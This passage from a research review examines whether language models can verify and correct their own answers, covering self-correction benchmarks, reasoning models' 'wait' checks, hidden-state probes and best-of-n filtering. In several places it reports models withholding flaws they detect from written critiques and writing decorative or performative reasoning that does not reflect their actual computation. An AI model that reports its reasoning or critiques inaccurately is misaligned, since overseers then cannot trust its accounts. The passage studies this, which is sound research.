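| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

On a multiple-choice test, oracle stopping can produce a large gain even if the model can't find errors. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that guessed at random among the untried options would fix half of GPT-3.5's wrong answers in two rounds. That would raise accuracy to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached with its own revisions. For GPT-4, random guessing would have reached 91.0%, more than GPT-4 reached with its own revisions.

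When GPT-3.5 rechecked its answers without access to the answer key, its accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell by almost half. Huang and colleagues attribute this to wrong options that seem somewhat relevant, which the model may switch to once the prompt casts doubt on its first choice. Llama 2's accuracy on the same test also fell, from 64.0% to 36.5%, even with a neutral prompt saying that its answer might be correct or incorrect.

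The results for GPT-4-Turbo are much less negative. With the prompt that worked best, its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8k and from 84.0% to 83.5% on CommonSenseQA. Each test had 200 questions, so each drop amounts to a single question. Revision didn't help the model on these tests, but the drops are too small to establish that it did harm.

A model that revises its answer generates more text than one that answers once, so a fair comparison also gives the baseline extra attempts. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticise each other's solutions. After two rounds and nine responses in total, this method solved 83.0% of GSM8k problems, while a majority vote over nine independent responses solved 88.2%.

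### Noticing an error, naming it and fixing it

A critique may fail because the model doesn't detect the error or because it detects the error but doesn't write it down. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried to distinguish these two causes in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They fine-tuned models to summarise one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary was flawed and write a critique of it. In one example, a summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom but left out that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft.

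Researchers had a model write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing the better one. The first used the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether a summary had a flaw. The second used the model's written critiques, with people judging whether each criticism was valid and how serious it was. The first method picked better summaries, even though the second had human help. This suggests that the models had information about flaws that they left out of their critiques. The first method's advantage stayed about the same as model size increased.

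A model may detect that a summary is probably flawed without knowing what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise a particular human labeller's writing style and have learned how good that person's summaries usually are. The model's probabilities did better than its critiques on satisfiability problems, but worse on addition and on a reading comprehension test.

Tyen and colleagues studied the next two steps, locating an error and fixing it. They collected 2,186 chains of reasoning that PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as sorting words and doing arithmetic, each labelled with its first mistake, if any. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4 was the best model at checking PaLM 2's reasoning, but it correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported none, in only 52.9% of cases. PaLM 2 was right in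 at most 24.7% of cases when checking its own reasoning. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers deliberately chose mostly chains that had led PaLM 2 to wrong answers.

A mistake in the reasoning doesn't always make the answer wrong. In one chain of thought, PaLM 2 was sorting the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". It left out "hypochlorite" in the fourth step but still gave all four words in the right order in its final answer. A check that correctly finds this mistake would still be wrong to reject the answer.

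Checking every step separately also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a model wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, and the objections are independent, it will object to at least one step in about 40% of flawless ten-step solutions. Tyen and colleagues found that accuracy on flawless reasoning fell as the checks became more elaborate. For GPT-4, adding written reasoning to each step's check raised accuracy from 65.3% to 90.7% on tracking objects but cut it from 67.7% to 10.3% on a logical deduction task.

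To test whether PaLM 2 could fix mistakes it didn't have to find, Tyen and colleagues gave it the location of its first mistake. The model rewrote that step until it produced something different, then continued from there. This repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the location was random. The researchers conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck, but even with the location, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task. The mistake labels also showed which reasoning was already correct and should be left unchanged, information that a model checking itself wouldn't have.

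### GPT-4 compared with an exact checker

In graph colouring, the solver colours a set of points using a fixed number of colours so that no two connected points match. Checking a solution only requires looking at each connection. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) found that GPT-4 coloured 16 of 100 small graphs correctly on its first attempt. When GPT-4 also checked its answers and revised them for up to 15 rounds, its final colouring was correct for one of the 100 graphs.

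GPT-4 had produced a correct colouring for 40 of the graphs, but it never recognised one as correct. It rejected 39 of them, wrongly claiming that specific pairs of points were connected and had the same colour. The other was kept only because it came in the last round. In a separate test of 500 colourings, most of which the researchers had constructed, GPT-4 accepted 5 of the 118 correct ones and 25 of the 382 incorrect ones. Only 17% of the colourings it accepted were correct, compared with 24% of all 500, so relying on its approval was slightly worse than not checking.

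The 2024 experiments added the Game of 24 and two planning tasks. Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a required order, and Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same problems by renaming everything. The exact checker is a program that always gives the right verdict. In the column for feedback, it also told GPT-4 the first error it had found, and in the column for fresh attempts, it simply picked out any correct answer among 15 independent ones:

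| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Exact checker, feedback | Exact checker, fresh attempts | True positive rate of GPT-4 | False positive rate of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 79.3% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 84.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 2.9% | 0.5% |

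Self-critique helped only on Blocksworld, where GPT-4 accepted most correct plans and its first answers were right fairly often. On the Game of 24, its verdicts look nearly as good, but few of the answers it judged were correct. If 5% of answers were correct, only 29% of those accepted by a verifier with those error rates would be correct.

On three of the tasks, GPT-4 did about as well when told only that its answer was wrong as when the checker named an error. Fresh attempts with no feedback often did about as well too, and accuracy on the Game of 24 reached 42% with 25 attempts. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from having many guesses and a checker that could identify the right one. On Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%. A majority vote didn't help much on any of the tasks, probably because each problem has many correct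 solutions, which split the vote.

### Which of these results still hold

These experiments used models from 2022 and 2023, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. When Stav and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2026, it did slightly worse on hard multiple-choice questions after revising its answers, which fits what Huang and colleagues had found. But it did much better after revision on satisfiability problems, which resemble graph colouring, so GPT-4's failure to recognise correct colourings doesn't show that language models in general can't do such checks.

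Even at the time, researchers disagreed about whether models can correct their own answers. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) contradicts Huang and colleagues in its title. Both can be right about different models and tasks, because whether revision helps depends on how accurate the initial answers are, how often revision fixes wrong answers, and how often it spoils correct ones.

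Locating errors apparently remained difficult in 2025. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested whether models could find the mistake in a student's solution when given a correct solution for comparison. According to its title, they couldn't. The paper didn't test whether models could find mistakes in their own work.

Huang and colleagues' objections to how researchers measure self-correction also apply to newer models. A fair test has to withhold the answer key from the model, state the whole task in the first prompt, and compare revision with other methods that use the same amount of computation. Reasoning models often check their work before answering, which makes their first answer harder to define. Testing them with a critique prompt therefore measures only what another check adds.

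## Checks that reasoning models make while they think

Reasoning models often write something like "wait, let me check" partway through a chain of thought, without being asked to review an answer. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model using only reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the model's rewards depended only on the accuracy and format of its output. Its developers still reported an "aha moment" during training, when the model began to reconsider what it had already written.

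### How a reward for answers can produce checks

In R1-Zero's training, attempt $j$ in a batch of attempts at one problem earns a reward $r_j$ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong (leaving aside the reward for format). The attempt's score is

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the batch. Training makes all the tokens of an attempt more probable if its score is positive and less probable if it is negative.

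Suppose four of eight attempts contain "wait, let me check", and three of those four reach the right answer, compared with one of the other four. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives right attempts a score of 1 and wrong ones −1. Training then makes the phrase more likely in three attempts and less likely in one, so the model will write it more often, even though checking itself was not rewarded.

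Training can reinforce a phrase that announces a check even if the phrase does nothing useful. If a model repeats a right answer and calls it a check, training reinforces the repetition along with everything else in the successful attempt. But training can't reinforce a phrase that the model never writes, so the habit has to start some other way.

Reasoning models' self-checking often comes from the base model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested the base model behind R1-Zero on 500 mathematics questions and found that it already wrote phrases such as "aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero wrote such phrases more often, but its answers weren't necessarily more accurate when it did. According to *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025), Liu and colleagues had earlier found self-reflection at "epoch 0", before reinforcement learning had changed the model.

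In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of the 18 models still almost never wrote "wait". One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, though it used the word only four times in 2.4 million tokens. Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning introduced the word much more reliably, in 13 of 14 models.

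Once a model uses the word "wait", reinforcement learning can make it more frequent or eliminate it. In OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, its frequency rose from 4.9 to 12.4 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues also taught a smaller model to write "wait" and then trained it with their own recipe. The word disappeared, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

Counting reflective words is a poor way to measure checking. *SRPO* (2025) reports that reflection became more frequent during a training run and cites this as evidence of a "self-verification" ability. However, its list of reflective words includes "but" and "maybe".

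### Does the answer change?

A check affects the outcome if the model would have given a different answer without it. This is hard to tell from the text, because a passage that only repeats a calculation can look the same as one that would have caught a mistake.

One way to test these checks is to count how often they change the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Another language model marked each line that proposed an answer, and the researchers treated everything after the first such line as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Depending on the model, reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to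 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is, because most first answers were already right and had nothing to correct. A second test avoids this problem by cutting the reasoning short. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect the first proposed answer and stopped Qwen3-8B there:

| Problem set | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, stopped at first answer | Tokens saved | Net share of errors removed by continuing |
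|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 49.4% | 54% |
| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% | 36.5% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 28.7% | 19% |
| OlympiadBench | 80.2% | 76.9% | 28.4% | 14% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 23.2% | 17% |

The last column shows the accuracy gained by continuing, divided by the error rate at the first answer. On MATH-500, the easiest set, continuing removed about half of the errors but used about half of the tokens. It removed a much smaller share on the hardest sets. These shares are probably a little too high. Stopping lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on average, more than reflection added for any model in the direct count, so the detector probably stopped some solutions too early.

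Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. For the 7B model, training raised the accuracy of the first answer by 7.7 points but the contribution of reflection by only 0.1. For the 32B model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3. This fits the finding in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that training a model to solve problems doesn't equally improve its ability to judge its own solutions. However, Kang and colleagues' method misses any check that comes before the first answer, such as one that catches an error partway through a derivation.

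### Altering a check and inserting an error

Altering a step shows whether the model relies on it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, make small random changes to the numbers in a step, cut the reasoning off there and ask for the result. They measure how much the change affects the probability of the answer the model gave after its full reasoning. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, then average the size of the two effects:

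$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

If altering a check lowers the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.20 when they are altered, the check's True-Thinking Score (TTS) is 0.105, the average of the two drops. The second comparison matters because a check of correct steps may add nothing when those steps are intact, but may still lead to the right answer when they are altered.

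Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its TTS is 0.005 or less. In an updated version of the paper, about 35% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote on mathematics problems were decorative, as were nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In some cases, the model gave a wrong answer when the researchers altered the earlier steps, even though they left a correct check in place. This is good evidence that a model can write a correct check and not use it.

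A low score doesn't prove that a step was useless in normal operation, though. In the test, the model must answer immediately after the altered step, so it can't notice that a number looks wrong and recalculate it.

Kou and colleagues did let the model continue. They gave OLMo-3 the start of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it did so after 47.1% of the openings with an error and 19.9% of those without. Afterwards, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%. A standard measure of how well a signal separates two cases is

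$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, and 0 means no separation. It rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so training made "wait" a better sign of an error as well as a more frequent word. Even so, most occurrences could be false alarms. If one step in ten contained an error and these rates held throughout, only about 24% of the occurrences would follow an error, compared with 21% before training. The test also doesn't show whether the model went on to fix the error.

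### Do these passages reflect real doubt?

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B with the models' internal activity. On easy recall questions, they could read the final answer from that activity long before the text revealed it. They call the reasoning written after that point "performative" because the model is already strongly confident in its answer. But backtracking and "aha" passages occurred almost exclusively in responses where the internal readings showed a large shift in the answer the model favoured. This is evidence that such passages are more than a habit of style, though it doesn't show that they caused the shifts.

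A change of strategy may reflect doubt without improving the answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) analysed more than a million chains of thought from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged that the model had changed strategy partway through in about 6.3% of them, and these were typically less accurate than the rest. The changes didn't necessarily cause the errors, because a model probably changes strategy more often on problems it finds difficult.

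Using a language model as judge also calls for caution. In a small audit by Kou and colleagues, one such judge's labels showed the share of sentences containing a revision falling from 26.0% to 12.9% during training, while human labels showed it rising from 1.3% to 15.9%. However, D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found good agreement between GPT-4o and human labels.

### Reading correctness from hidden states

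As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, using examples with known labels. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the numbers and turns it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, and the researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to the examples. The model's own weights don't change.

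Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether an answer that appears during a model's reasoning is correct. They split the chains of thought of six open reasoning models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to grade the answer in each part. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the end of the part. For an 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8k, 0.84 on a harder mathematics set and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe did much worse on a related Llama chat model that had not had that training.

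These probes may partly detect hard problems instead of wrong answers, because the AUROC pools answers to different problems. Two other results fit this explanation. A tenth of the way through the passage leading up to an answer, a probe could already predict to some extent whether the answer would be correct. A probe trained on GSM8k had an AUROC of only 0.56 on the logic puzzles, so it had learned something specific to mathematics.

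Zhang and colleagues also stopped the 8B model's reasoning as soon as the probe gave an answer at least a 0.85 probability of being correct. This used about 24% fewer tokens than full reasoning, and accuracy was 88.2% instead of 88.6%. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but don't use this information efficiently. The experiment shows that models often continue after reaching a right answer, but since accuracy didn't rise, it doesn't show that the unused information would help them correct wrong ones.

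### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can find information in a hidden state that has no effect on what the model writes. Researchers fit the probe to graded answers, and the model's later layers may not use the pattern it finds. To test this, researchers have to change the hidden state or switch off part of the model and see whether the output changes.

Lee, Sun and colleagues studied self-verification in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025). They trained a 3B model on Countdown, a puzzle like the Game of 24 but with a different target each time, such as making 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The model learned to list its attempts in a fixed format, marking 40 × 14 / 20 with "(this works)" and 40 + 14 − 20 with "(not 28)". Just before the model gave its verdict, a linear probe could usually predict it with more than 90% accuracy. Adding the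 direction the probe found to the model's hidden state could reverse the verdict.

They then looked for the parts of the model that make the comparison. Some attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, focused on the target number in the prompt. Switching off 3 of the 576 heads made the model reject its own correct solutions and go on searching in nearly all of 300 test cases. Other components, which pushed the model towards words such as "success", carried information about the verdict but were not essential to it. Switching them off made the model less certain, though "this" was still its most likely next word.

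Checking is unusually easy in Countdown, because the model only has to compare a result with a number in the prompt. Lee and colleagues note that many tasks instead require checking against general knowledge. Even on Countdown, a more general 14B reasoning model was harder to disrupt. With 351 attention heads switched off, it usually rejected a correct solution at first, then wrote "wait" and accepted it.

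Zhao and colleagues used a similar intervention to make models rely on correct checks that they had ignored. They found a direction in the hidden states that separates steps with high scores from decorative ones, and added it to the tokens of those checks. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of these cases.

### What a second check can still find

A separate verification pass may find little if the model has already checked its answers while reasoning. Suppose a model's first answers contain 20 errors, ten easy to catch and ten hard, and the model catches 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. If it fixes every error it catches, the first check removes nine errors and leaves eleven, nine of them hard. A second check with the same catch rates finds only 2.5 of the eleven on average. The share of errors caught falls from 45% to 23% because most of the remaining errors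 are hard, even though the model judges each kind as well as before.

The second check could do even worse if it repeats the first. A model that approved its answer because it misread the question may misread it the same way again. Either explanation predicts a small gain, but the remedies differ. If only hard errors remain, any new check by the same model won't help much. If the model is repeating its earlier reasoning, a check made without that reasoning in view might catch errors the model can recognise.

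An experiment could separate the two by having a model judge its remaining wrong answers with and without the original reasoning in view. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) instead classifies the failure in a first attempt and tests whether the model fails the same way after reflecting.

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro provide some indirect evidence from 2026. They had models complete an answer, then queried them again with an added instruction beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider." This raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.4 points when the model had been uncertain, as measured by how widely it spread its token probabilities. Spontaneous changes of strategy did not reliably help, even under high uncertainty. The second pass seems to have found errors that the first had left, but it was also a second attempt at the problem, so part of the gain may have come from resampling. These models also rarely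 changed strategy unprompted, so the result may not apply to models that check their work several times before they answer.

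## Whether models verify better than they generate

A self-check is worth the extra computation only if the model judges answers better than it produces them. "Better" could mean that its judgments are right more often than its answers, that the answers it accepts are more accurate than its answers in general, or that it chooses among several of its own answers better than chance.

A verdict is more likely than an answer to be right by luck, because it is a choice between two options rather than among many. This difference alone is not a reason to expect models to verify better than they generate. Suppose a model knows nothing about someone's birthday and guesses a date, which is right about once in 365 tries. If it then calls every guess incorrect, its verdicts are right about 364 times out of 365, but they are useless because they reject every answer and don't show which guess is best.

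### Problems with a short check

A more serious argument, from computer science, is that checking a solution can be easier than finding one. Checking a completed 4×4 Sudoku grid takes twelve small steps, one for each row, column and block, to confirm that it contains the numbers 1 to 4. Solving the puzzle can require trying numbers and backtracking. As grids get larger, the work of checking them grows slowly, while no known method solves every puzzle quickly. The argument doesn't apply to a person's birthday, since no calculation shows whether the date is right.

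An easy procedure helps only if the model carries it out. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Anyone who can spell the word can check this, but the model receives it as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

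Song and colleagues had models solve 288 small Sudoku puzzles and judge their own solutions in writing, then measured how much accuracy rose when they kept only the solutions the model rated well. For the 72B version of Qwen-2, it rose from 8.8% to 25.8%. For the 7B version it didn't rise at all, and most other models gained little or nothing. Llama-3 70B, also a large model, lost 0.8 points, while the later Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5. The researchers suggest that most models' training data includes people checking mathematics, but not Sudoku.

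Knights and Knaves puzzles also have a short check. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver works out from people's statements who is which. The checker only has to confirm that every knight's statement is true and every knave's is false. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested Google's Gemma 3 models as judges on 60 of these puzzles. Depending on the prompt, the 4B model's verdicts were right 53% to 60% of the time and the 27B model's 68% to 90%. The 27B model did worst with the prompt written specially for these puzzles. That prompt included instructions to examine the deductive logic and whether the solution had considered all cases, which may have led the model away from the short check, which requires only the final answer.

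### A theorem about generating and classifying

Even where no short check exists, a good generator must arguably be able to judge statements. To avoid false statements, it has to give them low probability, so its probabilities must already separate valid statements from errors. Kalai and colleagues proved a formal version of this for base models.

They divide all plausible statements into a set of valid ones, $\mathcal V$, and a set of errors, $\mathcal E$. They then define a classification test. Half of the test statements come from the training data, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random. A fixed rule classifies a statement as valid if the model generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, and as an error otherwise. If $\mathrm{err}$ is the chance that the model generates an error and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the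 share of test statements that the rule misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta$$

The fraction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training distribution above it.

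When a model answers questions, the theorem uses the numbers of right and wrong answers to each one. Suppose a model has to give the birthdays of 100 people. It knows 80 of them, and for the other 20 it gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. The rule rejects every date for the 20 unknown people, because 1/365 is just below the threshold. Its only mistakes are rejecting those people's correct dates. Correct dates make up half of the test, and 20% of them belong to those people, so the rule misclassifies 10% of the test. The model's output and the training distribution each have 80% of their probability above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The theorem then gives a lower bound of 19.7% on the model's error rate ($2 \times 0.10 - 1/364$), and the actual rate is 19.9%.

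The rule makes about half as many errors as the model does, so in this sense classifying is easier than generating. But Kalai and colleagues build the rule from the model's probability of generating each statement, without asking the model to judge it, so the rule isn't a self-check. The theorem would hold even for a model that couldn't understand the question "Is this answer correct?"

The test also uses random errors rather than the mistakes the model tends to make. Suppose the model in the example puts all its probability on one particular wrong date for each of the 20 people. The rule then accepts every wrong answer the model gives, so it is useless as a filter. It still misclassifies only about 10% of the test, because a random wrong date rarely matches the model's wrong date. The theorem doesn't reveal the problem, because $\delta$ rises to 0.20 and the lower bound falls below zero.

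Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps $\delta$ small because, if rescaling all the probabilities above the threshold would improve the model's fit to the training data, training should rescale them. Post-training has other objectives and can break this calibration. A model can avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", but its $\delta$ would be large if the training data usually give an answer.

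Assuming that the training data has no errors leaves out falsehoods the model learned from that data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends a 2024 theory by Kalai and Vempala, in which truth depended only on the training documents. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates under that theory if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia.

A model's probabilities can reflect doubt that its replies don't express. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The variation suggests that the model spread its probability over many dates, like the model in the example, yet it never declined to answer. In the version of their paper published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*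 (2026), Kalai and colleagues blame evaluations that reward guessing by giving no credit for "I don't know".

### Picking the best of several answers

To compare generating with judging, a researcher has to put both on one scale. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, did this by sampling several answers to each question from a model. The accuracy of a randomly picked answer is the generation score, $S_{\text{gen}}$. They then showed the model all of its answers and had it choose the best one, and the accuracy of its choices is the discrimination score, $S_{\text{disc}}$. The measure of interest is

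$$\text{DG-DIFF} = S_{\text{disc}} - S_{\text{gen}}$$

If three out of five answers to a question are right, a random pick is right 60% of the time, so the model has to beat 60%. This baseline removes the advantage the model would get from lucky guesses if its accuracy on right-or-wrong verdicts were compared with its accuracy on open-ended questions.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are not reliably better at discriminating among their own answers than at generating them. They tested whether 14 models, including Llama 2 and 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, did better by choosing among their own answers than by picking one at random. The tasks were GSM8K, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench, a set of instructions on which GPT-4 graded the responses out of 10. The researchers excluded GPT-4 Turbo on MT-Bench to avoid having it grade itself, which left 55 comparisons. Choosing was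 significantly better in only two, both on TriviaQA, where Llama-2 70B rose from 53.2% to 56.4% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 67.1% to 69.2%. On average, choosing lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on TriviaQA and made almost no difference on the other two tasks.

That conclusion is fair, but the averages make the stronger models look worse than they were. Llama-2 7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on TriviaQA, and without it the average change there is a gain of 0.2 points. Jiang and colleagues note that their strongest models (the two versions of Llama-3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo) improved on nearly every task. Scores rose in 14 of 15 comparisons, though never by much more than two points. Most of these gains are too small to be statistically significant individually, but that doesn't rule out a real improvement.

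One objection to the comparison is that choosing among answers can matter only if they differ in quality. Jiang and colleagues sampled at a fairly low temperature, 0.7, and a strong model will often give five right answers or five wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo already got 93.6% on GSM8K, so perfect choices could have added at most 6.4 points, and probably fewer.

The prompt for choosing is also longer than the one for answering, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge could be a handicap. They tried several remedies. Scoring each answer separately made little difference. Tripling the number of worked examples reduced the loss on GSM8K from 5.9 to 3.9 points for the chat version of Llama-2 70B, but increased it for the smaller 13B version.

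In another experiment, they replaced the models' wrong answers with ones that were easier to rule out. For trivia they used correct answers to other questions, and for mathematics they multiplied or divided the wrong numbers by 100. The models then chose better on both tasks, and on trivia they did much better than a random pick. The models could evidently tell right answers from wrong ones, but their own wrong answers were too plausible. The replacements resemble the random errors in Kalai and colleagues' theorem, while the models' own errors resemble a wrong date that the model rates as likely.

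Jiang and colleagues also suspect that training on next-word prediction is part of the cause. Two older Google models, Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, were instead trained to fill in missing or corrupted text, and choosing among their own answers raised their accuracy by 4 to 6 points on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. But the models also differed in their training data.

### Filtering 128 answers per question

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and had the model judge each answer once. They used base models, because post-training may already have taught a model to judge itself. One judge read the probability of "Correct" against "Incorrect", much like P(True), and kept the answers at or above the 80th percentile for their question. Another had the model write out its reasoning and a score from 1 to 10, and kept answers scoring at least 8. The table gives the results for Qwen-1.5 on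 GSM8K. The two gaps are gains in percentage points, and the relative gap is the share of the possible improvement, averaged over questions:

| Model size | Accuracy before filtering | Gap, probability of "Correct" | Gap, written score | Relative gap, written score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8B | 32.8% | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4B | 50.2% | 4.6 | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7B | 53.2% | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.5% |
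| 14B | 63.9% | −5.6 | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32B | 70.3% | −2.0 | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72B | 74.6% | 4.8 | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The written check helped every model with 1.8B or more parameters, while using the probability of "Correct" produced bigger gains for some models and large losses for others.

Song and colleagues report that the relative gap grows steadily with pretraining computation, and they conjecture that each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. The figures mostly fit this, although the 7B model did worse than the 4B one. The absolute gap shows no such trend, since stronger models leave fewer errors to remove. Chat versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5 didn't show the trend even in the relative gap, so the trend may not apply to the models people use.

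They also conclude that small models can't improve themselves this way, because nearly all of those models' gaps were zero or negative. That is true of the smallest Qwen-1.5, but the results are less clear for Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B. Most of their gaps were positive, though the ones from written checks were below one point.

On factual questions the gap was close to zero even for the largest models, as one would expect where no short check exists.

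Jiang and colleagues tested five of the same base models on GSM8K, so their results are roughly comparable. All figures are changes in accuracy in percentage points:

| Model | Choosing one answer (Jiang and colleagues) | Keeping answers with a written "correct" (Song and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama-2 70B | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | −3.6 | 2.7 |
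| Llama-3 70B | 1.1 | 3.9 |

Filtering did better for all five. A filter only has to remove some of the wrong answers, while choosing requires the model to identify the single best answer in a long prompt. Still, the two papers' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both report gains of at most a few points for large models and almost none for Llama-2 7B.

### Self-training as a test

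If filtering a model's answers by its own verdicts improves them, developers can train the model on the answers it accepts and then repeat the process. This tests how much information the verdicts contain. Filtering the accepted answers again with the same verdicts changes nothing, because they have all passed already. A second round can therefore help only if the verdicts change or the first round of training copied the accepted answers imperfectly.

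Song and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models from 7B to 72B. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. When asked for 64 verdicts on the same answer, the larger models mostly gave the same verdict each time, which fits the explanation that later rounds add little new information.

Repeated training also made the answers less varied. The models became more likely to answer a question correctly at least once in a few attempts, but less likely to in many attempts, because on some questions they settled on a wrong answer that they judged to be correct. When Song and colleagues filtered by the true answers instead, this loss disappeared.

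Accuracy can rise after self-training for reasons other than good verification. Song and colleagues found that the 7B and 14B models improved by more than the gap after one round because they also learned to put the answer in the required format.

Qi and colleagues compared self-training with the same training on true labels. They had Gemma 3 models write eight solutions to each Knights and Knaves puzzle and judge each solution 16 times. Training then favoured solutions that the model mostly accepted over those it mostly rejected. In another version, the model revised rejected solutions using its own feedback, and training favoured the accepted revision over the rejected solution. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight. The column for the model's own verdicts shows the best of four acceptance thresholds:

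| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revision | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
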